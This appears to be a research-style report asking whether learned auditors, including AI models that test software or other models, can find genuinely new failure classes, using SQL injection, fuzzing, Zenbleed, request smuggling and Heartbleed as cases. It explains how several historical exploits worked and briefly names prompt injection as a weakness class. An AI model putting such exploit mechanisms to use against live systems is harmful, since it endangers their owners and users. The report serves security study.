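# Can learned auditors catch new kinds of failure, or only recombinations of known ones?

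## What counts as a new failure mode, and what an auditor needs to catch one

A learned auditor is a trained model that searches software or another AI system for faults. Security researchers use learned auditors to look for vulnerabilities in programs, and AI developers use them to test other models and monitor them in use. It is an open question whether learned auditors can find kinds of failure that nobody has described before, or only new examples and combinations of known ones.

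It is hard to define a new failure mode because a fault can be new to one program but belong to a very old type. Drupal's *amazee.ai Private AI Provider* (2026), a security advisory of 9 September, describes a flaw in an add-on that connects websites to AI services and to a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. The add-on built database commands from filter values without cleaning those values properly. This kind of software is recent, but a hacker magazine explained the same mistake on 25 December 1998.

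In this report, a *failure mode* is a way a system goes wrong, described generally enough to cover many examples. An *instance* is one concrete failure in one system, like the hole in the Drupal add-on. A *class* is a named kind of failure whose members share a mechanism, and the Drupal hole belongs to the class SQL injection. A *variant* is an instance closely modelled on a particular earlier one, often left behind by an incomplete fix. A *recombination* joins familiar elements in a way nobody had before.

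### SQL injection, from 1998 to 2026

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Many websites build a command by joining the developer's text to text a visitor typed. According to MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard reference entry on SQL injection, this is a weakness unless the program removes or quotes any SQL in the visitor's text, because the database may otherwise read that text as part of the command.

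Jeff Forristal, writing as rain.forest.puppy (1998), gave the first public description of SQL injection in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article for the magazine Phrack. In one example, a web page looks up the owner of a phone number. Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in a row, so if a visitor typed a number and then a second command, the server ran both. Where leftover text from the developer's command would have caused a syntax error, the visitor could add two hyphens, which turn the rest of the line into a comment. The visitor needed no database password because the web page had already logged in.

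The same article describes a variant of the trick. One of Microsoft's page formats doubled each single quote (') that a visitor typed, which kept the visitor's text inside the developer's quotation marks. But numbers in SQL aren't written in quotation marks, so in a numeric field the doubling gave no protection and the original trick worked unchanged.

VulnCheck's *Softaculous Virtualizor before 3.2.9 SQL Injection via Social Login Callback* (2026) describes a recombination. Virtualizor, a control panel for virtual servers, lets people log in through an account with another company, which passes back their email address. An attacker could register an account there under an email address containing SQL, and Virtualizor would then log the attacker in as administrator. SQL injection and third-party logins were both old, and a researcher at Del Security found that one could be carried out through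 the other.

Some cases are harder to classify. In *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, an early follow-up to the Phrack article, Astley and Rain Forest Puppy combined two Microsoft behaviours. The database engine behind Access would run program code embedded in a text expression, and Microsoft's web server ran database commands with system-level privileges. Together these gave a remote attacker full control of the machine. The attack looks like a recombination, but the first behaviour seems to have been a new finding itself.

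According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* (2026), the company's AI model Claude, acting as a learned auditor, found an SQL injection hole in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, in February 2026. Ghost let visitors choose the order of the tags they requested, and it pasted their text into the part of the database command that set the order. The fix passes the text to the database separately, as a parameter, so the database never reads it as a command. Forristal had recommended passing user input this way in 1998.

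An auditor that found only new instances of known classes would still be well worth having, because old classes still do harm. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reported that by late May researchers had identified more than 700 domains affected by attacks through the Ghost vulnerability. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, runs a vulnerability database whose *CWE-89* page lists 28,532 records of SQL injection.

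### New causes and new harms

A finding can be new in two ways. An unfamiliar mechanism that breaks a property someone was already checking is a *new cause* of a *known harm*. A failure that breaks a property nobody was checking is a *new harm*.

An auditor can catch a failure with a new cause without having foreseen that cause. Suppose that in 1997 the owner of an online phone directory, who has never heard of SQL injection, adds a made-up person to a private table and sets an alarm to go off whenever that name leaves the server. A visitor types a number followed by a database command, the server returns the private table, and the alarm goes off. It would also go off if an employee linked the table to a public page by mistake. To set the alarm, the owner only had to know that the private table must never leave the server.

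An alarm set on a made-up name would have missed the Ghost vulnerability, because no database row ever left the server whole. The attacker could put yes-or-no questions about the hidden data, and Ghost would return either a normal result or an error. Anthropic's demonstration recovered an administrator's email address, a scrambled password and a secret key this way in about 2,600 requests. Whether that counts as a new harm depends on how someone wrote the property down. The attack violates "private data stays private" but not "this name never appears in the output", and a simple program can check only the narrower wording.

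Forristal's discovery had the same ambiguity. A colleague reported the behaviour to Microsoft, which by Forristal's account replied that it was not a problem. Presumably Microsoft thought SQL Server was working as intended, since it was receiving valid commands and running them. "At that point, there were no real security properties fronting a database," Forristal told Kerner (2013), in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*. Someone checking for data theft would have seen SQL injection as a new cause of a known harm, while someone checking only that the database executed SQL correctly would have found no failure.

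This difficulty is general, because a program's makers usually don't write down all the rules it must not break. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a security policy as the set of valid behaviours for a system and calls it "generally implicit". The glossary also mentions faults that only someone who knows the business could tell from legitimate behaviour. These faults produce no clear error, so automatic analysis may well miss them.

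### Search, oracle and recognition

Every auditor has two parts. The *search* determines which inputs the auditor tries or which code it reads. The *oracle* decides whether an observed behaviour is a failure, and may be a crash detector, a rule, a trained score or a person. The alarm in the phone directory is an oracle without a search. It could detect SQL injection, but would never have done so if no visitor had typed a second command.

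Two oracles for the same flaw can differ greatly in strength. For the February report on Ghost, an Anthropic researcher ran Claude's attack program and confirmed that it extracted the secrets. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026) records that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported the same hole after only reading the code. Nobody had reproduced that report by running anything. Both reports were correct, but the second relied on a judgement about what the code would do. Such a judgement can be mistaken, so it is weaker evidence than secrets extracted by a working attack.

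A new failure mode requires a third step, *recognition*: seeing that a finding stands for a class. This took no effort with Ghost, because the class already had a name and Anthropic filed the flaw under it. In 1998, SQL injection had no name. Microsoft and Forristal had both seen the same behaviour. Forristal had tested only SQL Server 6.5 but asked readers whether Oracle and Informix databases were vulnerable too, which suggests Forristal suspected a general pattern. *Jeff Forristal*, a speaker page from the security conference Black Hat, credits Forristal with "the first publicized recognition of SQL injection", and "recognition" seems the right word. The name took longer to settle, and over a year later *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) still referred to "SQL hacking".

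Search, oracle and recognition can be split between machines and people. A machine might find the first example of a new class of failure and log it as one more odd bug, and a person might recognize the class only months later. A fair account of who found the new failure mode has to credit each step separately.

### New to whom, and when

To call a class new, one needs a list of the old ones. In security the usual list is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains. Its compilers took faults that people had observed in real code, abstracted them and grouped them into common classes, as MITRE recounts, and published the first version in 2006, eight years after the Phrack article. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced in October, contains 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. (CWE has its own ladder of terms, in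 which SQL injection is a "base" weakness and "class" means something broader.)

Additions to the CWE list are a poor guide to how often new kinds of failure appear. The list held 808 weaknesses in September 2019 (MITRE, 2019) and 916 in December 2020 (MITRE's *News & Events*, 2020). Part of that growth came from a change in scope, because MITRE only began including hardware weaknesses in February 2020. Before then, the list left out even the hardware flaws that chip designers knew well.

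The list can also lag. Version 4.16, current by December 2024 according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2024), added a weakness named "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers text that a language model wrongly treats as instructions. The programmer Simon Willison had popularised the name "prompt injection" for such attacks in September 2022. An auditor that reported a prompt injection weakness in 2023 would have found something missing from the list but already well known to anyone who followed the subject.

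Whether a single instance counts as new also depends on the date. On 15 February 2026 the Ghost flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds or exploits it. Ghost's developers released a fix within days. Mythos Preview's report of the same flaw reached Anthropic's tracker on 29 March, about six weeks after the fix, when the flaw was no longer new. Anthropic later merged the report into the earlier record.

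A learned auditor's training data also matters, because language models are trained on advisories, patches and textbooks in bulk before they audit anything. A copy of Forristal's article is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. If a model reports a flaw that somebody has already published, a tester cannot easily tell whether the model analysed the code or reproduced something from training. The March report on Ghost may well have come from analysis of the code, but the dates do not rule out recall.

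Testers can reduce the problem by using only flaws that were discovered after the training data ends. This rules out memory of the specific flaw, but the model may still have learned about its class. Claude's February finding was new to Ghost's maintainers, for example, but SQL injection had presumably appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. A *held-out class test* is stricter. The experimenter removes a whole class of flaws from a detector's training or design, then tests the detector on that class. This can be as simple as deleting rows from a table for a small classifier, but for a large language model, someone would have to remove every discussion of SQL injection from the training data, decide which related flaws to remove as well, and retrain the model.

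### Is recombination a limit?

*The Creative Mind* (1990), by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which help show how much a learned auditor would miss if it could only recombine what it has met. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Exploratory* creativity works within a structured style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a branch of chemistry, and finds new possibilities there. *Transformational* creativity changes one of the rules that define the style, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden also separated what is new to the mind that produces it from what is new in history.

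The Virtualizor hole looks combinational. The numeric-field variant looks exploratory, since one can find it by methodically checking which inputs SQL's grammar allows. The discovery of SQL injection itself is the obvious candidate for transformation, but a rather weak one, because batches of commands, comment marks and pages that pasted user text into queries were all ordinary features in 1998. Forristal compared the fiddlier attacks to writing a buffer overflow, an older technique in which input overruns the memory set aside for it. One could fairly call the whole discovery a recombination. The novelty of Spectre, the processor flaw published in 2018, is disputed on similar grounds.

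Recombinations can also become classes of their own. When a number grows too large for its storage and the resulting error causes a buffer overflow, MITRE calls this a chain of two weaknesses, and the chain is common enough to have its own CWE number. The entry on language-model prompts has nearly the same title as the one on SQL, with a prompt in place of the SQL command. If moving an old mechanism to a new kind of system can yield a new class, then limiting an auditor to recombinations rules out much less than it seems to.

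This defence proves too much, because if the elements are small enough, every human discovery is a recombination. The phrase describes a limit only if the elements have a fixed size. One reasonable choice is to use the weaknesses that people had already named by a given date. An auditor that knows those weaknesses can try combining them, and could find Virtualizor that way. But it could not have found SQL injection that way in 1998, because Forristal combined product features that nobody had listed as weaknesses.

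On that reading, the difficulty lies more in the oracle than in the search. A program could have found the right input for SQL Server by trying enough of them, but something still had to judge the result a failure when the manufacturer, looking at the same result, did not. A trained model may be able to make that judgement about a property missing from its training data, or it may only be able to apply judgements people have already written down, and the definitions allow for either.

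## Fuzzers: searching with random inputs

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and checks each run for signs of failure. Most fuzzers contain no record of past vulnerabilities, which makes them a useful baseline for learned auditors. If random inputs can uncover a kind of failure that nobody has described, an auditor's training data doesn't by itself limit what the auditor can find.

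Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* to a stormy night when rain on a phone line added stray characters to the commands one of them was typing. They were surprised that these characters crashed standard Unix programs. They wrote a generator of random characters, called fuzz, and scripts that ran each program on fuzz's output and then looked for the memory dump that Unix leaves after a crash. They counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. They tried 88 programs on several versions of Unix, and between 24% and 33% of the programs failed on each version.

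Some people already knew about crashes like these. Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix, had once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main program directory, and many crashed. In an email that McVoy (2022) quotes, Ritchie's colleague Douglas McIlroy recalled that "nobody was surprised; and nobody was moved to fix the offenders".

### The format-string bug in the C shell

One of the Wisconsin crashes belonged to a class that had no name yet. The C shell is a program that runs the commands a user types, and an exclamation mark makes it repeat an earlier one. The random characters included `!o%8f`, a request to repeat the last command that began with "o%8f". There was no such command, so the shell built an error message containing "o%8f" and passed it to printf, C's standard printing function.

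The printf function treats the first text it receives as a template, in which each percent sign marks a gap that the program should fill with a value. Here `%8f` specified a decimal number eight characters wide, but the shell had supplied no number, and on one type of machine it crashed. Miller and colleagues worked this out, then wrote a second input by hand that specified a number 888,888,888 characters wide. Most versions of the shell hung while printing spaces. They recommended a simpler printing function that doesn't use templates.

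That diagnosis correctly and fully explained the failure, but not why the bug was dangerous. Templates can also contain `%n`, which makes printf store the number of characters printed so far at a memory address the program supplies. If an attacker writes the template and the program supplies no address, printf uses whatever value is in the expected place, which the attacker can often control. By 2000, about a decade after the study appeared in print, attackers were using this to take over servers. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) credits the Wisconsin study with finding format-string vulnerabilities years before attackers widely exploited them.

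The three researchers warned that overflowing an input buffer was a potential security hole, and pointed to the Internet worm that had recently spread that way. But they filed the C shell crash under "interaction effects", as one of their more interesting oddities, rather than as a security problem. One likely reason is that people gain nothing by crashing their own shell. An attacker could exploit the bug only in a program that prints text from strangers, which the test did not involve.

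In this report's terms, the search and the oracle both worked in 1990, but recognition failed. The mistake resembles SQL injection, because in both cases a program treats a user's text as instructions. Neither class of bug had a name at the time, so nobody could have noticed the resemblance by checking a list of known classes.

### Coverage guidance and sanitizers

The Wisconsin generator created each input from scratch, so it couldn't build on near misses as modern fuzzers do. The best known modern fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses as its running example.

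A user starts AFL with a few valid inputs, called seeds, such as small image files for an image reader. AFL picks a seed, changes it at random points, and runs the program on the result. A special compiler has already added code to the program to record which branches each run takes. AFL keeps the altered input as a new seed if it reaches code that no earlier input reached, and otherwise discards it. In one of Böhme's experiments, AFL repeated this cycle about 1,500 times a second.

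Keeping such inputs can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. A random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. With coverage guidance, a file with the right first byte reaches the code that checks the second byte, so the fuzzer keeps it and works from there. Each byte takes about 256 tries, or roughly 1,000 for all four, not counting tries that change other parts of the file. The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, because a file with three right bytes then takes the same path as a file with none.

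A better search helps little if the failures it triggers go unnoticed. A C program can write past the end of a block of memory and keep running with no visible error. The Wisconsin study found a similar problem with null pointers, which are references to nothing. A program that followed one crashed on Sun 4 computers, but VAX computers wrongly tolerated the mistake, so it went unnoticed there.

A *sanitizer* makes such errors visible on any machine. AddressSanitizer, the most widely used, has the compiler insert a check before the program's reads and writes. It keeps a map of which bytes the program may currently use, leaves forbidden strips between blocks of memory, and marks a block as forbidden once the program has released it. If the program touches a forbidden byte, it stops and prints a report. Without such a check, a program that reads too far may keep running normally, as servers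 did when attackers used the 2014 Heartbleed flaw to read secrets from them.

AddressSanitizer checks a fairly general property, that a program must use only memory it currently owns. The check works whether the bad address came from a miscounted loop, a number that grew too large or some mechanism nobody has thought of yet, so it can catch new causes of a known harm. It still misses some errors, such as an overflow from one field into another inside the same block, which normally touches no forbidden byte.

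### What OSS-Fuzz finds

Google has fuzzed open-source software continuously since 2016 through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. By its own count, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. It had grown to 1,311 projects by September 2025, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026).

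Shirai and colleagues also sorted 61,444 of the service's bug reports into MITRE's broadest categories of weakness. In C and C++, about half were resource-management failures, which include buffer overflows, timeouts and running out of memory. Control-flow failures, such as failed internal checks and runaway recursion, made up 79% of the bugs in Python, 50% in Java and 47% in Rust. OSS-Fuzz had labelled 23.48% of all the bugs as vulnerabilities.

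These figures depend on what the oracle can detect as well as on which bugs the software contains. Shirai and colleagues caution that Python's high share of control-flow bugs may only mean that fuzzers are bad at detecting anything else in Python. Their list also includes the MITRE category that covers SQL injection, but their examples for it are programs reading past the end of a list. A web application doesn't crash when it exposes its database to an attacker, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes will not report the flaw.

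*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the false-positive rate of OSS-Fuzz near zero and contrasts it with AI agents that scan code, which often raise many false alarms. But OSS-Fuzz assigns each crash a type and a severity automatically. A crash with a cause that nobody had ever described would presumably be labelled as another buffer overflow, and someone would have to read the code behind it to notice anything unusual. The C shell crash went unrecognised even though someone had read the code behind it.

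Fuzzers also miss failures that they could detect but never trigger. A fuzzer reaches a library only through a *fuzz target*, a short piece of code that passes the random input to particular functions. Google has used language models to write extra targets, and The Hacker News (2024) reported that these exposed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. According to Google, the existing human-written targets could not have found it. The language models widened the search without changing the oracle, and the flaw was an out-of-bounds write, one of the oldest classes of bug.

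Even when a fuzzer reaches the faulty code, it may not trigger the bug, because a line can run correctly on millions of inputs and fail only on a rare combination of values. Fuzzers missed one such bug in the video library FFmpeg, which a language model later found.

### Zenbleed: a program compared with itself

Crashes are a poor sign of processor bugs, because a random program generated by a fuzzer may crash even when the processor is working correctly. Ormandy's *Zenbleed* describes two established ways to detect bugs instead. One is to follow each random instruction with its inverse and check that the processor returns to its starting state, but this is hard to do with the complicated instructions of desktop processors. The other is to run the same program on a second processor or a simulator and compare the results.

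Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, combined the two ideas. Modern processors work on several instructions at once, and predict which way a program will branch so that they can start on the next instructions early. These shortcuts should not affect the program's output. Ormandy's fuzzer generated a random program, then made a copy with extra instructions that force the processor to finish one step before starting another. The copy should run more slowly but produce the same output. If the outputs differ, one of the shortcuts has caused an error.

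The search also needed a substitute for code coverage, since a processor has nothing quite like it. Ormandy used performance counters, which count events inside the processor, and had the fuzzer favour programs that triggered unusual events. This led the fuzzer, without any hint from Ormandy, to an obscure optimisation that turned out to be one part of the bug.

The bug affected AMD's Zen 2 processors. When a program clears the upper half of a large register, the processor saves time by marking that half as zero and releasing the storage behind it. Sometimes the processor does this early, on a wrong guess, and has to undo it. It then removes the mark, but by then the storage may hold another program's data, which now shows up in the register. An attacker could collect about 30 kb per second from each core this way, fast enough to catch passwords as people logged in. Ormandy (2023) warned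 in the public advisory of 24 July that the attack worked even between virtual machines, which cloud companies use to keep customers apart.

Ormandy compares the flaw to a use-after-free, a familiar software bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Finding one inside a processor was a surprise, but it could be called an old mechanism in a new place. Whether it counts as new hardly matters for the search, because nobody had given the fuzzer a description of use-after-free or a rule about clearing registers. It had only the requirement that two versions of a program should agree. Processor makers fuzz their own products extensively, and Ormandy attributes the discovery to the new feedback and the new oracle.

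The same oracle can expose quite different mechanisms. Google's *The Reptar CPU Vulnerability* also discusses it in an account of an Intel processor flaw involving a feature for copying short strings quickly. But the oracle misses flaws that leave the final results correct. A table by Google (2023) compares Zenbleed with Downfall, an Intel flaw that also leaked old register contents and that a researcher found by analysing the processor's design. In Downfall, the stale data reached only instructions that the processor was running on a guess and would later cancel, so the final results would presumably have been correct and comparing them would have revealed nothing.

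### The HTTP Garden: servers compared with each other

*Differential testing* compares several programs that are supposed to do the same job. *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) applied it to web servers. A request to a website often passes through a filtering gateway before it reaches the server that answers it. If the gateway and the server find different boundaries between requests, an attacker can hide a second request inside the first and get it past the filter. Security researchers call this request smuggling.

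One disagreement arose from a request in which Kallus and colleagues gave the length of the contents as 0200. Several gateways read this as 200 bytes. The web server LiteSpeed read it as 128, because it used a C function that treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8). LiteSpeed therefore stopped reading 72 bytes early and treated what followed as a new request, which the gateway had never inspected. Neither program crashed, and the gateways had broken no rule. Testing either program alone would have given no obvious sign of a problem.

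The HTTP Garden sends the same input to many servers, each set up to return its interpretation of that input. Where coverage data is available, it uses that data to choose which inputs to alter next. Most of the differences it finds are harmless because the HTTP standard leaves many choices open, so it discards those that match a prepared record of each server's permitted quirks. Of the rest, it keeps only those that persist after the input passes through at least one gateway in the collection. Kallus and colleagues found 122 distinct discrepancies and reported over 100 bugs, of which they judged 39 exploitable.

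This filtering is based on existing gateways, so it discards some differences that could become vulnerabilities later. Kallus and colleagues describe a common violation of the standard that would be dangerous only behind a particular kind of gateway. They know of no such gateway, but somebody could write one. A person reading the raw differences might keep cases like this, but would also have to read a great many harmless ones.

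Most of these findings were new instances of request smuggling, the class Kallus and colleagues had set out to find. Smuggling normally depends on mistakes in two programs, but a flaw in OpenBSD's gateway, relayd, was enough on its own. Certain forbidden characters made relayd join one header to the end of the previous one after it had already checked the request's stated length. An attacker could use this to change the length that relayd passed on, and so smuggle a request to any server behind it, including another copy of relayd. Kallus and colleagues knew of no earlier vulnerability that allowed smuggling between two copies of the same program.

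Differential testing depends on the programs making different mistakes. Three web servers written in Python all read the length `0_ff` as 255, because Python's standard number reader ignores underscores. If Kallus and colleagues had compared only those three, they would have missed the mistake. They found it because they also tested Apache Traffic Server, a gateway that stopped at the underscore and read zero.

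### Estimating what is left to find

Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not estimate how many bugs remained in a program. Böhme borrowed a partial answer from ecology. A biologist catching insects in a forest wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species.

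The estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has produced. To see why it works, suppose behaviour i appears with probability pᵢ on each input. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all behaviours, because a new behaviour must be absent n times and then appear. The expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives almost the first sum, with exponent n − 1 instead of n.

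Suppose a fuzzer has tried 1,000,000 inputs and 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 20/1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000, so finding one should take about 50,000 more inputs. If no input has crashed the program yet, a crash would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most about 1 in 50,000. *STADS* and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) both use the estimate as an upper bound in this way.

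In Böhme's example, AFL ran for 12 hours on an image library and tried 63.6 million inputs. It followed 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would follow a new path. Twelve hours later, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The formula assumes that each input is an independent draw, but AFL chooses inputs based on earlier ones. Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as the fuzzer ran, but a related forecast missed a sudden jump in coverage from about 71% to 83% within five minutes.

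A more serious limit is what counts as a behaviour. In Böhme's example, two inputs count as different only if they take different paths through the code or if one crashes and the other doesn't. Suppose 500 of the million inputs had made the program return another user's private record, without crashing and along the same path as an ordinary lookup. The count of 20 and the estimate of 1 in 50,000 would not change, although the program was leaking private records 25 times as often as that. Böhme states that the guarantee covers only vulnerabilities the analysis can detect and inputs the fuzzer can generate. More fuzzing would not reveal the leak unless someone decided that returning another user's record is a failure and added a check for it.

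A fuzzer can find a new class of failure without having learned anything about old ones, if its oracle checks a property general enough that the new failures violate it. Checking that a utility did not crash was enough to expose a format-string bug, and checking that shortcuts did not change the result was enough to expose Zenbleed. People chose these properties and worked out what the failures meant. A learned auditor would go beyond a fuzzer if it could do either itself.

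## Static analysers: checking code against written rules

A static analyser examines a program's code without running it and reports the places that break its rules. It can check code that a fuzzer can't easily reach, such as a driver for a device the tester doesn't own. But somebody has to supply the rules. A fuzzer can work with one general requirement, such as that the program must not crash, but static analysers mostly use a separate rule for each kind of mistake.

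### Following data through a program

Many security rules concern text or numbers that come from strangers. The analyser marks such data as *tainted* where it enters the program, then marks everything the program computes from it. If tainted data reaches a dangerous operation, called a *sink*, and the program hasn't checked or cleaned it on the way, the analyser reports a fault. Here is a version of the phone directory:

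```
1  name = read_from_visitor()
2  command = "SELECT phone FROM people WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
3  run_on_database(command)
4  printf(name)
```

Suppose the rules list `read_from_visitor` as a source of tainted data and `run_on_database` as a sink. The analyser marks `name` on line 1 as tainted, marks `command` on line 2 because it contains `name`, and reports SQL injection on line 3.

Line 4 contains the format-string bug that crashed the C shell, because the visitor's text becomes printf's template. The analyser has marked `name` as tainted, but it reports nothing because printf isn't on its list of sinks. It would miss this kind of bug in any program. Adding printf to the list would take a minute, but someone has to realise that it belongs there.

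### Heartbleed

An analyser can also miss a bug whose class it covers. OpenSSL, the encryption library, gained a "heartbeat" feature in version 1.0.1, released in March 2012. One computer sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the text back. OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the sender stated, without checking that the text was that long. In an example from ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, an attacker sends the word "bird" but asks for 500 bytes. The server returns "bird" and whatever comes next in its memory, which may include passwords and keys.

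Wheeler reports in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that two groups found the flaw independently. Neel Mehta and colleagues at Google discovered it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon found it on 2 April with a new extension to their fuzzer. The flaw became public on 7 April.

Commercial static analysers had missed Heartbleed. John Regehr's *Heartbleed and Static Analysis* notes that one of them, Coverity, reported 151 defects in OpenSSL, but Heartbleed was not among them. Reading past the end of a buffer was an old class of bug, but Coverity had not recognised the length as tainted, according to its own account, Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*. OpenSSL passed the data through a complicated series of structures and pointers between reading it from the network and copying the text. An analyser that followed every such path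 would have raised too many false alarms or taken far too long, so Coverity's designers had accepted some misses. A comment in the code labelled the field as record data, but the analyser did not use comments.

Coverity's engineers also struggled to follow the path by hand. Then they noticed that OpenSSL swapped the order of the two bytes that gave the length. Most computers store the bytes of a number in the opposite order to the one networks use, so programs often swap them when a number arrives from outside. The engineers wrote a rule that treats a number as tainted if the program has swapped its bytes and joined them into a larger number. The analyser reports a fault if the program then uses that number as an array index or as the length of a memory operation. With this rule, it found Heartbleed and flagged a handful of other places in OpenSSL, which the engineers hoped were false alarms.

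Coverity (2014) announced the update on 25 April, 18 days after the flaw became public. GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* confirms that the same rule worked in CodeSonar, a rival analyser that had also missed the bug. Trail of Bits' *Using Static Analysis and Clang To Find Heartbleed* (2014) describes a similar check for the free Clang analyser. In a second post, *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, Regehr called the idea "simple, sensible, and obvious — in retrospect". One commenter on that post wrote that people at Microsoft had known the trick for over 15 years.

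The byte-swap rule gave the analyser a new way to recognise where untrusted data comes from, but it added no new class of failure. People worked out this method by studying a bug that others had already found.

Regehr also described an approach that doesn't depend on where the data came from. The analyser Frama-C tries to prove that no memory copy can run past the end of either buffer, and it issues a warning for any copy it can't prove safe. Regehr expected it to flag Heartbleed. However, Frama-C needs far more human help than Coverity, and he would not have planned on getting OpenSSL through it within three weeks.

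Böck (2015) demonstrated another way around the problem, fuzzing, in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, a year after the disclosure. Böck wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL talked to each other, saved the opening message to a file and had the fuzzer AFL alter it, without giving it any information about heartbeats. AddressSanitizer checked for bad memory accesses. After about six hours, it stopped the program when the function that handles heartbeats tried to read 32,768 bytes past the end of a block of memory.

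However, Böck knew there was a bug to find, and tried not to let this influence the set-up. AFL was also barely known in early 2014, and Böck had failed to make an earlier version work with AddressSanitizer. The experiment shows that a general memory check was enough to expose Heartbleed, but not that anyone could easily have run this check in time.

### How many bugs the rules catch

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel tested three popular analysers, Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs, on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects. They ran the tools on the code from before each fix and got 5,247 warnings. They kept a warning if it pointed to a line the fix changed, or if it disappeared after the fix. That left 153 pairs of a bug and a warning, which they checked by hand. Together, the three tools had found 27 of the 594 bugs, or less than 5%.

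Checking by hand mattered a great deal. An earlier study had counted a bug as found if any warning fell on a faulty line, and put the share of bugs found at 50% to 95%. Habib and Pradel give the example of a multiplication function that went wrong for some numbers. A tool flagged the faulty line, but only because the function lacked an optional label that Java programmers put on certain functions.

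Habib and Pradel then examined 20 randomly chosen missed bugs. Fourteen were specific to the application, such as a special case the programmer had forgotten, and matched no pattern the tools supported. It was often hard to tell whether the program's behaviour was a mistake. This is again the problem of unwritten requirements, which a longer list of general rules would not solve.

Security bugs are a narrower category, and analysers do better on them. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six tools on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The best tool, a commercial one, missed 47% under the most generous criterion, which required it only to flag any affected function for any reason. It missed 80% when it had to flag every affected function and name the right broad class. The best combination of tools still missed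 between 30% and 69%. The tools correctly identified only 2 of the 19 vulnerabilities in the two classes that the fewest tools covered.

Both studies are now old, and the tools have gained rules since. The largest recent test, *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), used 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025, half of them vulnerable and half fixed. The 2021 release of CodeQL, a widely used analyser, raised at least one security alert on 7.1% of the vulnerable snapshots, and the 2026 release did so on 20.7%. But the share of fixed snapshots with alerts also rose, from 7.5% to 21.3%, so the newer release was no better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code.

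These percentages are a rough guide at best. Tang and colleagues counted any alert in the files they scored, whatever it was about, and some of those files did not contain the vulnerability. When they examined the largest swings in the scores, they found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts touched a line that the fix had changed. In one case another analyser, Semgrep, reported eight uses of memory after a C++ `delete` command, but the code was in C and `delete` was the name of a variable.

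Smaller recent studies also found that static analysers miss many vulnerabilities. *QLCoder* (2025) reports that CodeQL's standard rules caught 20% of 130 published vulnerabilities. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested AI-generated code that people had checked for particular weaknesses, and found that CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep 54%.

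Tang and colleagues traced some of the misses to their causes. A fix to BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, made it refuse connections from input devices that the user had not paired. No release of CodeQL flagged the missing check, and neither of the two authentication rules the researchers inspected covered such a policy. Nagios, a monitoring program, could pass an empty pointer to functions that then tried to use it. CodeQL had a rule for empty pointers, but it was switched off, so the researchers switched it on and tested it on a small reconstruction of the code. It still found nothing, because CodeQL treats pointers as valid by default and the empty one came from a different function.

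### Variant analysis: from one bug to its relatives

Adding a rule is easier in CodeQL than in most analysers, because its rules are separate from the engine that applies them. The engine turns a program into a database of its functions, variables and data flows. A rule is a query on that database in a language called QL. Someone who has found one bug can describe it as a query and search for others like it, which is called *variant analysis*. In plain words, a query for relatives of Heartbleed might read:

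```
find every memory copy
where the length comes from swapped bytes
and no earlier check compares it with the data received
```

The first version of a query usually needs adjusting. If it returns only the original bug, the author can loosen it, perhaps by accepting any number from the network. If it returns hundreds of harmless copies, the author can add a condition that excludes them. The author then reads the remaining results and decides which are real bugs.

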